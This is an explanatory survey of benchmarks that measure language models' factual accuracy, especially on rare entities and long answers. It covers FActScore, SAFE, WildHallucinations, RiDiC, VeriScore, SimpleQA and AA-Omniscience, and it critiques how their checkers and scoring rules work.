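PerplexityAI's drop in accuracy on rare entities conflicts with earlier findings by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues that models with retrieved text answered short questions about rare entities nearly as well as questions about popular ones. Min and colleagues point out the conflict but don't resolve it. One likely reason is that a biography needs dozens of facts, while a single retrieved paragraph can answer a short question. Searching the open web for an obscure name can also return pages about someone else, and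 text based on those pages counts as a failure even if it is true of that other person.

Precision also fell in the later parts of biographies for all three systems. Min and colleagues suggest two causes: biographies tend to open with facts that the training text repeats often, such as nationality and profession, and an early error can lead to others. A wrong profession, for instance, may be followed by false details of a career in it. The labelling rules probably exaggerate the decline, because facts that depend on an earlier error are labelled irrelevant and count as failures. Still, a test with one-line answers would not detect the decline, so a model's accuracy on short questions may overstate its accuracy in longer answers.

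### Thirty PerplexityAI errors

PerplexityAI scored only 71.5%, which surprised Min and colleagues because it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. They randomly sampled 30 of its unsupported facts and looked for the cause of each.

In ten cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted PerplexityAI on a word, date or name. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been his league's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. In three more cases, the contradiction went beyond a single word. In one, PerplexityAI wrote that King James II was William Waldegrave's grandfather, apparently after misreading a long sentence about the family title. James was the grandfather of a much earlier Waldegrave.

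Seven were statements that Wikipedia would probably have included if they were true. Their absence is convincing evidence against the claim that Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra*, since neither page mentions the other. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charity, which his page could easily omit.

Five more were subjective statements, often copied from Wikipedia. For example, PerplexityAI presented a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman as fact. Of the last five, three were errors by the checkers, one was an irrelevant statement that followed a failed search, and one concerned an award on which Wikipedia contradicts itself.

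Only 13 of the 30 statements directly contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Not-supported facts made up about 12% of what PerplexityAI wrote when it answered, so if the 30 are representative, only about 5% of its statements directly contradicted Wikipedia. This rough estimate comes from a very small sample, but it is far below the 28.5% failure rate in the headline score.

PerplexityAI gave a citation for 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones, so a citation was almost no help in judging whether a sentence was true.

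### The automatic estimator

Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues built a program to estimate the score. InstructGPT splits the text into atomic facts, as before. For each fact, the program retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia article, gives them to a language model with the fact, and asks "True or False?". The score is the share of facts that the model labels true.

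One version adds a second test, which hides the words of the fact one at a time, uses another model to estimate how likely each hidden word is given reference text, and averages the estimates. The program accepts the fact only if this average is high enough and the first model also answered "True". The second test helps when a name is misleading. Several versions accepted the false statement that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, but the hidden-word test rejected it using a passage that describes him as Canadian.

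The estimates varied a good deal with the method:

| Who or what checked the facts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human checkers | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT from memory | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Small LLaMA model with passages and the hidden-word test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

ChatGPT was a very poor fact-checker without the passages. At least for this early model, asking again whether each statement was true did not work as a replacement for looking it up. ChatGPT estimated the score of its own biographies at 90.1%, more than 30 points too high. Guessing at random whether each fact was true would have given an estimate of about 50%, which is much closer.

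Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for the estimator, meaning that its score is within 2 percentage points of the human score. This holds only with the best version for each system. The LLaMA version is within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. The ChatGPT version is within 0.8 points for PerplexityAI, but 5 to 7 points too high for the other two. Someone testing a new model has no human score to compare with, so they can't know which version to trust. Min and colleagues recommend running both.

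An accurate average can also include many wrong decisions, because facts wrongly accepted and facts wrongly rejected cancel out. Min and colleagues therefore measured how well each version identified unsupported facts, using an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged facts that were unsupported and the share of unsupported facts that were flagged. The ChatGPT version scored 87.5% on InstructGPT's biographies but only 65.8% on PerplexityAI's. The LLaMA version fell from 83.2% to 53.3%. The estimator worked worst on the most accurate text, where errors were fewer and subtler. This is a reason for caution when researchers apply the same method to newer assistants, which make far fewer errors.

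Most of the ChatGPT version's mistakes came from retrieval. In 70% of 30 wrong decisions, none of the retrieved passages directly supported or contradicted the fact. To reject the claim that an actor appeared in a film, for example, a checker may have to read the entire page and find no mention of the film.

Min and colleagues then ran the estimator on biographies of 500 other people written by 12 models. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had nearly the same precision, but GPT-4 averaged 61 facts per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37, and declined fewer requests (12% compared with 16%). At a precision of about 60%, the estimate from the LLaMA version of the estimator, GPT-4's biographies contained more supported facts than ChatGPT's but also more unsupported ones, about 24 per biography compared with 15.

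Some of the open models did far worse. Databricks had trained one of them, Dolly 12B, partly on text written by its own staff, and the model's biographies mentioned the company 26 times. They wrongly named the mixed martial artist Zubaira Tukhugov as its founder.

The estimator is better at ranking models than at measuring how accurate they are. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt it with open models and ran it on ten of the original sets of biographies. For the same ChatGPT biographies, the two original estimators gave scores of 71.6% and 60.4%, and the new one gave 46.5%. Across the ten models, the new scores had a correlation above 0.99 with each set of original scores, and they put the models in the same order as the original ChatGPT-based estimator. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the models' scores on that estimator ranged from about 17% to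 73%, and almost any sensible method would separate models that far apart. GPT-4 ranked first with one of the original estimators and ChatGPT ranked first with the other.

The new estimator's low scores may come from how it splits the text into facts. When Lage and Ostermann gave their checking model the facts that humans had prepared for the original 183 people, the model scored ChatGPT at 60.0%, close to the 58.3% that human checkers gave it. A FActScore is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which program produced it.

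### The comparison with humans

Min and colleagues also used the automatic estimator to score human-written biographies of the same 500 people, taken from DBpedia. They found that these scored higher than the biographies written by any of the 12 models, and concluded that all the models were "substantially less factual than humans".

DBpedia is a public database extracted from Wikipedia, and its summary of a person is the opening passage of that person's Wikipedia article. The human biographies were therefore almost certainly Wikipedia text. They averaged 29 atomic facts, about as many as an opening passage would be expected to contain. The estimator checked these facts against passages from the same person's Wikipedia article.

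This makes the comparison circular. If Wikipedia has the wrong birth year for someone, the human biography repeats the mistake and is marked correct, while a model that gives the right year is marked wrong. Min and colleagues use the same reasoning when they note that PerplexityAI should have scored 100% by copying the correct page, since the human biographies are essentially copies of that page.

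Any shortfall from 100% in the human score is therefore a poor measure of human error. It mostly reflects the estimator's mistakes, along with any edits to Wikipedia between the two copies. The mistakes could be substantial, because Min and colleagues found that the LLaMA version gives too low a score to human-written text and other text that Wikipedia strongly supports. The circularity raises the human score and the estimator lowers it, and neither effect depends on how often people get facts wrong.

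DBpedia had no biography for 11% of the 500 people, and Min and colleagues treated these cases as abstentions. But a missing database record is not the same as a person deciding that they don't know enough to answer. Min and colleagues chose the 500 people in the same way as the first 183, who all had Wikipedia pages, so somebody had presumably written about every one of them.

Wikipedia's editors worked from sources, while all 12 models answered from memory. The study did not include people writing biographies from memory or on demand with a browser.

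The result does support the narrower claim that in 2023, someone who wanted a biography that agreed with Wikipedia was much better off reading Wikipedia than asking a chatbot. This is useful to know if Wikipedia is accurate, which researchers have to test separately against other sources.

Min and colleagues contrast their result with earlier claims that language models approach human performance on complex tasks, and they describe writing biographies as "fairly easy". It is easy for someone with the article open, but hardly anyone could write even one correct sentence from memory about the people in their "very rare" band, who had fewer than 100 mentions and fewer than 100 page views.

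## Machine-checked long answers about people, places and things

The main FActScore study was small because people checked every statement by hand. Later researchers used language models to check statements, so they could test more models on more subjects, including many that Wikipedia doesn't cover. They found that newer models also write less accurately about rare entities than about common ones. The size of this gap is hard to determine because the scores depend heavily on the evidence the checker receives.

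### LongFact and SAFE

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced a set of prompts called LongFact and a checking program called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). This project is separate from the short-question test by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues. LongFact has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, according to *Beyond Precision* (2026). GPT-4 wrote the prompts, some about objects and some about concepts.

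Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe how SAFE works:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, using nearly the same prompt as FActScore.
2. It rewrites each fact to make sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
3. It discards facts that it considers irrelevant to the question.
4. It looks for evidence on Google and judges whether the search results support each remaining fact.

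Wei's team also added a form of recall to the score, in a measure called F1@K:

precision = supported facts / all facts

recall = supported facts / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported facts that counts as a full answer. Suppose K is 26. An answer with 18 supported facts out of 20 has a precision of 90%, a recall of 69% and an F1@K of 78%. A longer answer with 28 supported facts out of 40 has a precision of 70%, a recall of 100% and an F1@K of 82%. The longer answer scores higher even though it contains 12 unsupported facts and the shorter one contains 2.

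This kind of recall counts facts regardless of their importance, so an answer about a river could get full recall without saying where the river is. It also works poorly for rare entities, because Song and colleagues set K, the number of correct facts needed for full recall, to the median number of facts that models gave in a domain. K is therefore the same for a president and a minor footballer. If only ten facts about the footballer are on record, a model that gives all ten correctly has a recall of 38%.

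SAFE's labels matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts, at less than a twentieth of the cost, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. The researchers called this "superhuman" performance. Critics questioned that word in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, where AI researcher Gary Marcus suggested it might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker.

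The annotators may have been better than this result suggests. Song and colleagues say that SAFE's evaluation used only FActScore's biographies, so the annotators were presumably the freelancers hired by Min and colleagues, who had to rely on Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web. If the 100 disagreements were typical, the annotators got about 21% of the facts wrong, yet pairs of them had agreed on 88–96% of labels. People who made that many careless mistakes would not agree so often. Much of the gap probably arose because the annotators correctly marked facts as missing from Wikipedia and SAFE found those facts elsewhere.

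The comparison tested how well each side checked statements that a model had already written. Neither side had to know anything about the people in the biographies, so the result doesn't show whether a model writing from memory makes fewer errors than a person would.

LongFact also provides little evidence about rare entities, because its topics were not selected by popularity. When Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o with their own version of F1@K, it scored 86.7 on a sample of LongFact prompts and 56.7 on FActScore's biographies, which include obscure people by design.

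### Entities from real chats

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on 7,919 names drawn from a million conversations between users and chatbots. The names range from Nigeria and the Vietnam War to a driving school and a podcast. The researchers asked each model for a paragraph about each name, then used FActScore's procedure to check the paragraphs against up to ten web pages from a Google search. For 52% of the names, none of those pages came from Wikipedia, so a test like FActScore can't cover many of the things people ask about. The researchers dropped any name with no usable web page, so the most obscure subjects are missing here too.

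| Model | Web search | Supported facts | Requests answered | Facts per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No | 93.4% | 72.6% | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o | No | 92.3% | 95.5% | 26.7 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | No | 87.0% | 88.1% | 30.3 |
| Command R+ | Yes | 85.6% | 97.2% | 27.2 |
| Sonar-Large (70B) | Yes | 85.2% | 97.7% | 40.9 |
| Sonar-Small (8B) | Yes | 83.5% | 97.9% | 44.9 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | No | 78.6% | 91.0% | 27.4 |

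Claude 3 Haiku came first partly because it declined more than a quarter of the requests. On the 5,891 entities that all five leading models wrote about, GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 95.1%, but only 39.7% of its paragraphs were free of unsupported facts. The second figure matters more to someone who reads a whole paragraph and believes it.

Search did not consistently improve accuracy. Sonar-Large, Perplexity's search product built on the larger Llama model, had slightly lower precision than that model without search. The smaller Sonar scored about 5 points higher than the Llama model of the same size. These comparisons put search at a slight disadvantage, because the Sonar models attempted more of the entities and wrote longer answers. Zhao and colleagues also switched search off in four products and counted a paragraph as right only if every fact in it was supported. Three of the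 four did worse without search, while Sonar-Large did better. This scoring penalises long answers, such as those of the Sonar models.

The benefit of search was clearer for rare entities. Zhao and colleagues estimated rarity by how poorly a language model predicted an entity's name without any context. This measure is crude, since an odd spelling can make a famous name hard to predict. Models without search did much worse on the rarer names, while models with search declined less. But in a further comparison, all eight models, including two with search, did worse on entities without a Wikipedia page.

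To find out why search-augmented models still made errors, the researchers examined 119 unsupported facts from two of them. In 44% of cases, the model had retrieved the right text but did not follow it faithfully. For example, according to one page, the creator of the software libGDX began developing a framework called AFX in mid-2009, but the model wrote that libGDX dated from 2009. Irrelevant search results accounted for only 4%. Another 18% involved web pages that contradicted each other, and 28% were mistakes by the automatic checker.

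### Rivers, disasters and cars

WildHallucinations measured rarity only after collecting its entities. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) instead built rarity into the selection. Its dataset, RiDiC, has 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models.

The researchers took every Wikidata item of each kind that had an English Wikipedia page and ranked the items by page views in 2024. As in *Head-to-Tail*, the head, torso and tail each account for a third of the total views. Only 81 of the 40,914 rivers are in the head, including the Yangtze and the Rio Grande. The Grand River in Michigan is in the torso, and the River Yare in England is in the tail. The researchers aimed for 100 head, 200 torso and 700 tail entities of each kind, spread over four world regions where possible. The heads for rivers and disasters were too small, so they added more entities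 from the tail.

RiDiC excludes very short Wikipedia pages and pages that editors had marked as incomplete, because these contain too little to check an answer against. This left about 4% of the 426,449 rivers in Wikidata. The entities in its tail are therefore only moderately obscure and have decent articles.

Three models wrote about each entity in English: GPT-5 and two small open models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion. Another small Llama model split the answers into atomic facts and checked them against the entity's Wikipedia page. These are the shares of facts that it found to be supported:

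| Subject and model | Head | Torso | Tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivers, GPT-5 | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Rivers, Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 25% |
| Rivers, Qwen 2.5 | 61% | 45% | 27% |
| Disasters, GPT-5 | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Disasters, Llama 3 | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| Disasters, Qwen 2.5 | 74% | 70% | 42% |
| Cars, GPT-5 | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| Cars, Llama 3 | 53% | 48% | 32% |
| Cars, Qwen 2.5 | 58% | 49% | 35% |

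Precision fell from head to torso to tail for every model and subject, though in some cases it stayed nearly level between head and torso. GPT-5 lost a smaller share of its precision than the small models did, but still a good deal. It also wrote almost as many facts about obscure rivers as about famous ones (27 compared with 30), so an answer about an obscure river had about 14 unsupported facts, while one about a famous river had about 8.

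The absolute numbers are much less reliable than the ranking. When Braslavski and colleagues repeated the check with extra pages from a Wikipedia search, GPT-5's scores for head entities fell by 8 to 12 points, even though more evidence can't make a true statement false. The checker saw only the five best-matching paragraphs, so irrelevant text may have displaced or obscured the useful passage. GPT-5's score for tail rivers, however, rose from 50% to 53%. The gap between head and tail shrank from 24 points to 13 for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters and from 14 to 8 for cars. So nearly half of GPT-5's apparent drop on rare entities depended on which pages the checker received.

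A simpler test suggests that the remaining drop is real. Braslavski and colleagues extracted each river's length from the answers and compared it with Wikidata's figure, without using a language model as judge. GPT-5's typical error (the root mean square) was 51 km for head rivers, 67 km for torso rivers and 99 km for tail rivers, even though less popular rivers are generally shorter. Llama's error rose from 84 km for head rivers to 223 km for tail rivers, and Qwen's from 86 km to 256 km. Wikidata also contains errors, such as listing the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long when Wikipedia gives 156 miles. But such errors affect all three models' results, and GPT-5 was clearly better in every tier.

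The three models also wrote in Chinese about the entities that had a Chinese Wikipedia page. From English to Chinese, GPT-5's precision fell from 50% to 35% for rivers, from 45% to 39% for disasters and from 45% to 40% for cars. Much of this drop may come from the checker, a small Qwen model. When the researchers translated FActScore's facts and sources into Chinese, the automatic score was 7.8 points below the human one. Adding search results cut GPT-5's overall score for Chinese answers about rivers from 38% to 20%. The Chinese figures depend too much on the checker to be a good measure of GPT-5's accuracy in Chinese.

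### Statements that nobody can check

One of GPT-5's answers shows how limited sources can lower the score. GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength and brought heavy rain, local flooding and gusty winds to Texas and Louisiana. The checker accepted only the gusty winds when it used the storm's own Wikipedia page, but it accepted all four facts when it had more of Wikipedia available.

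In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini generate roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each new article. They checked samples against Wikipedia where it had a page on the subject, and labelled claims as supported, contradicted or undecided so that claims the sources didn't settle weren't counted as false. In articles two links from Bush, Wikipedia supported 85% of claims, contradicted 1% and left 14% undecided. Six links away, where the subjects were generally more obscure, it supported 56%, contradicted 1% and left 43% undecided.

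Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not make more false claims about such subjects, and that the evaluation can't reach the model's knowledge of them. This conclusion is too generous, because if a model invents a detail about a minor engineer, a page will rarely exist to contradict it. Zhao and colleagues checked unsupported facts by hand and found that 73–81% were real mistakes. Their models were older, but the evidence gives no reason to assume that most of the undecided claims are true. The figures show only that between 56% and 99% of the claims six links away were true.

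Newer models still invent facts about things that don't exist. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked three models to list everything they knew about 100 made-up subjects, such as the "Valdora Strait", and told them to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. GPT-5.4 made 213 claims about 22 of the 100, DeepSeek V3.2 made 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout made 617 about 91. A checker that looked for sources on the Valdora Strait would probably label such claims undecided rather than false.

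### One researcher's own biography

Another way to deal with thin sources is to choose a subject whose life the checker already knows. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the errors himself. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) reports 29 models, although the full results have 33 rows.

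Thirteen of those rows show no errors, including the rows for GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and some much weaker models, such as GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.1 made 2 errors, Gemini 3 Pro made 4 and Grok 4 made 9. The smaller of OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b, made at least 10. The false details were usually plausible: a birth year of 1978 instead of 1981, an interest in photography, a major European research grant, and several research groups with convincing acronyms.

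The result shows that a model can write about a fairly obscure person without inventing anything. Monperrus could also catch errors that other checkers would miss, since they would be unlikely to find a web page stating that he isn't interested in photography.

But one biography can't establish how often a model does this. A model that produced an error-free biography for only one person in five would still have a 20% chance of making no errors in this one. The ranking is also unreliable. GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o, and o3-mini made no errors while the newer o4-mini made 7. These differences seem to reflect luck or style more than knowledge.

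Answer length also affects the error counts, because Monperrus didn't divide them by the number of claims. The longest answer, from gpt-oss-20b, had the most errors. It was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, which had none. Another model avoided errors by saying that there was no widely recognised figure of that name.

Monperrus considers himself representative of average people because he isn't widely known. He is less famous than most people in FActScore's upper bands, but as a professional researcher he has publications, software and staff pages on the web. Most people have far less, so a model may do worse on them or decline to answer more often.

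### Padding, judge errors and proposed fixes

Automatic scores also depend on how much a model says that is too obvious to get wrong. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a paragraph about the University of Cambridge breaks down into 33 atomic facts. These include "The University of Cambridge is a university", "It is a university", and three facts about visitors coming to see its colleges and buildings. The paragraph also lists the university's six schools but names one twice. That mistake affects one fact in 33, so it lowers the score by only 3 percentage points.

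VeriScore, the method of Song and colleagues, tries to fix this at the first step by extracting only verifiable claims, meaning claims about a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. The extracting model is given the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace pronouns without SAFE's rewriting step. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and compares the claim with up to ten results. In 360 comparisons of claim lists, human raters preferred SAFE's list only 26 times. They complained that SAFE extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number" and split one statement about a museum into four overlapping facts.

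*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor. But better extraction doesn't make up for missing evidence. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against the search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged the contradicted and undecided claims into "unsupported".

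In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested how far VeriScore's results depend on these choices, using a small Llama model and several versions of it with extra training meant to improve accuracy. True but irrelevant claims counted as correct, and removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies. Very short answers also had an advantage. One version had the highest precision of all while averaging less than one claim per biography.

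The choice of evidence mattered more. Checking the same claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the models' ranking. No training method changed the results that much, so a small difference between two models' scores means little unless the same checker used the same evidence for both.

Amatya and colleagues also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their two annotators agreed, VeriScore's verdict was correct for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The untrained model's measured precision on biographies was 35%, but if the audit's error rates hold there, the real figure is about 57%. This estimate is rough because the audit was small, but it shows that an automatic score can be far too low even when nearly every claim the checker accepts is correct.

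The human labels used to judge the automated checkers are imperfect too. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was seriously ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

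*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that PhD-level specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of test claims hidden in AI-written research reports from their own fields. Four in five of these claims contained a deliberate error, so the specialists must have missed at least about a quarter of the errors. Research claims are harder to check than birthplaces, and SAFE also did badly on them, scoring 27.5 points below the researchers' own checker.

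Huang and colleagues then required any AI checker that disagreed with a label to present its evidence, and the specialist decided whether to change the label. After four rounds, the specialists' accuracy had risen to 90.9%.

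## Short questions answered without search

Scores for long answers depend heavily on which checker a study uses and what evidence that checker receives. Short questions with a known answer avoid most of this problem, because the grader only has to compare each response with an answer key. The main public tests of this kind are SimpleQA, its corrected version SimpleQA Verified, and AA-Omniscience. Models answer all three without looking anything up, so the scores reflect what a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't. But all three tests use questions chosen because models find them hard, so their scores are not error rates for ordinary use.

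### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, a test by Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, has 4,326 questions that paid workers wrote while browsing the web. Each response is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The questions include who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985 (Akiko Kumahira).

Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer. A worker could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" would both be right. The question had to ask for the city or the company. The answer also could not change over time, so a question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. The researchers kept a question only if a second worker gave the same answer as the first. They estimate that about 3% of the remaining questions are faulty. For example,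 John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year has two right answers.

To keep the questions hard, workers also saw four responses to each one from OpenAI models, and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. For most of the project, all four responses came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the researchers took one of the four from GPT-3.5 instead, which made the questions slightly easier.

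This rule is the main reason that a SimpleQA score doesn't indicate error rates in ordinary use. Suppose a model always gets 900 of 1,000 ordinary questions right and has a 40% chance of getting each of the other 100 right. It would average 94% on the full 1,000. If workers used this model to choose the questions, they would discard the 900 easy ones and keep nearly all of the hard ones, and the model would score about 40% on the resulting test.

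The rule could have produced a test that was hard only for OpenAI's models. Wei and colleagues therefore also tested Anthropic's Claude models, which did no better. These are some of the 2024 scores, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Wrong among attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% |
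| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 91% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 79% |

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku answered very few questions correctly, but GPT-4o mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers because it almost never declined to answer. Models that reason before answering declined more often than similar models that don't. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests these models may use the reasoning to detect when they lack an answer.

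SimpleQA's F-score does little to discourage guessing. It equals twice the number of correct answers, divided by the number of questions plus the number of attempts, so one more attempt raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right would have raised it on average. Wei and colleagues mention a milder form of this problem, which their fixed penalty for wrong answers would remove.

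They also tested whether models can tell which of their answers are wrong. When they asked for a best guess and a percentage confidence, accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it. They then asked each question 100 times. The more often the most common answer came up, the more likely it was to be right, and for o1-preview its frequency roughly matched its accuracy. This suggests that users can check an answer by asking the same question again in a new conversation. If the answer changes, at least one version is wrong. A stable answer is weaker evidence, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

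### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found many repetitive questions and some wrong answers in the original. For instance, 119 of the questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Several others asked for the vehicle registration codes of Indian districts or for the episode of *South Park* in which something happened. The researchers, who work at Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions and measured the F-score of Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step:

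| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start with SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Drop sites that restrict AI developers' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolve or drop conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
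| Accept a range of values for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Drop questions that leading models all got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The two steps that dealt with the answer key raised the same model's score by 4.4 points, so some of its apparent errors had been faults in the test. For example, the key gave 2,111,578 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and a model that answered 2,111,532 got no credit. The corrected key accepts answers within about 5% for numbers this large and within about 1% for most medium-sized ones, but small counts must still match exactly.

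In the final step, Haas and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly, to leave room for future models to improve. This removed most of the gain in scores, so models score almost the same on average on SimpleQA Verified as on the original SimpleQA. The new test is a more reliable way to compare models, but its makers still chose how difficult it would be.

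Dropping sites that restrict AI developers removed 30% of the remaining questions, regardless of their quality. Haas and colleagues note that the answer to a niche question may appear on very few websites. So this step may have removed some of the rarest facts, including ones developers had less opportunity to train on.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in 2025, with 55.3% of questions right and 43.6% wrong. Claude Opus 4 came seventh out of 13, with 19.2% right and 16.3% wrong, because it declined nearly two-thirds of the questions. When they did answer, the two models were about equally reliable, with 55.9% of Gemini's attempts right and 54.1% of Claude's. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are mainly useful for showing how the test works. Haas and colleagues found that models did almost perfectly once they could use tools such as search, so a low score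 does not mean that an assistant with search would get the same questions wrong.

Comparing scores on this test also requires knowing what instructions the models received. The research group Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified independently and reports plain accuracy. Until August 2026, it asked the questions without added instructions, and Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Epoch AI now adds an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

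This makes Epoch AI's scores a better measure of how much models can recall but a worse measure of how often they mislead people, because a model that would normally say "I don't know" now gives a wrong guess instead. It also shows that instructions can easily override a model's caution. A user who asks an assistant for its best guess, or a company that puts a similar instruction in its product, will probably get many more false answers about obscure subjects.

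### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, designed AA-Omniscience to penalise wrong guesses. The first edition, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. The company chose these domains partly for their economic importance, since they account for 44% of US wages.

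An automated agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, wrote these questions from authoritative publications and then revised or discarded the poor ones. For example, it first asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so it narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when someone last modified the documentation for Python 3.13, because the answer concerns the source page rather than the subject.

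The researchers also tried each question on models from many companies, which makes the test less likely to put any one model family at a disadvantage. They used the results to keep the set difficult, so the overall level of the scores partly reflects which questions they selected, as with SimpleQA.

The main result is the net score, in which one wrong answer cancels one right answer. A model therefore gains on average by answering whenever its answer is more than 50% likely to be right, which is a fairly low threshold. If a model answered 100 questions with a 60% chance of being right on each, it would get about 40 wrong and still gain about 20 points. The instructions are to answer only if confident, which suggests a higher threshold, but the scoring does not enforce one.

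Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, along with 600 that it had already published. It also corrected ambiguous or faulty questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1 as a result, and the company warns against comparing scores between the two versions.

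Artificial Analysis has published some of the new questions and kept the rest private. Across 86 models, the average net score was only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.991. This shows that the two sets were about equally hard at launch. If developers later train on the public questions, their models should start to score higher on those than on the private ones.

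### Rare entities or specialist facts?

None of these three tests ranks its entities by popularity, so they can't show how accuracy differs between famous and obscure ones. Haas and colleagues describe SimpleQA as mostly about niche or "tail" knowledge, and many of its questions are about rare entities, such as the small Colombian municipality of Motavita. But others are about obscure details of famous things, such as *South Park* or the exact day Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* went gold. A low score on SimpleQA is therefore evidence that models miss rare facts, only some of which are about rare entities.

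AA-Omniscience is even further from a test of rare entities. Jackson and colleagues deliberately avoided trivia. Their questions cover the energy content of a ton of coal coke, the type of error that JavaScript throws when a programmer uses the delete operator on "super.prop", and the number of arteries that enter the lesser pelvis. Neither coal coke nor JavaScript is rare, and the question about arteries doesn't concern a particular entity. Few people know these specialist facts, although many textbooks and manuals may contain them.

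The AA-Omniscience results are still relevant, because a model that lacks a fact can either guess or decline, whether the subject is a village or a programming language. But a model that declines sensibly on questions about law and software might behave differently when asked about an obscure footballer, and these results can't show whether it does.

### A year of AA-Omniscience results

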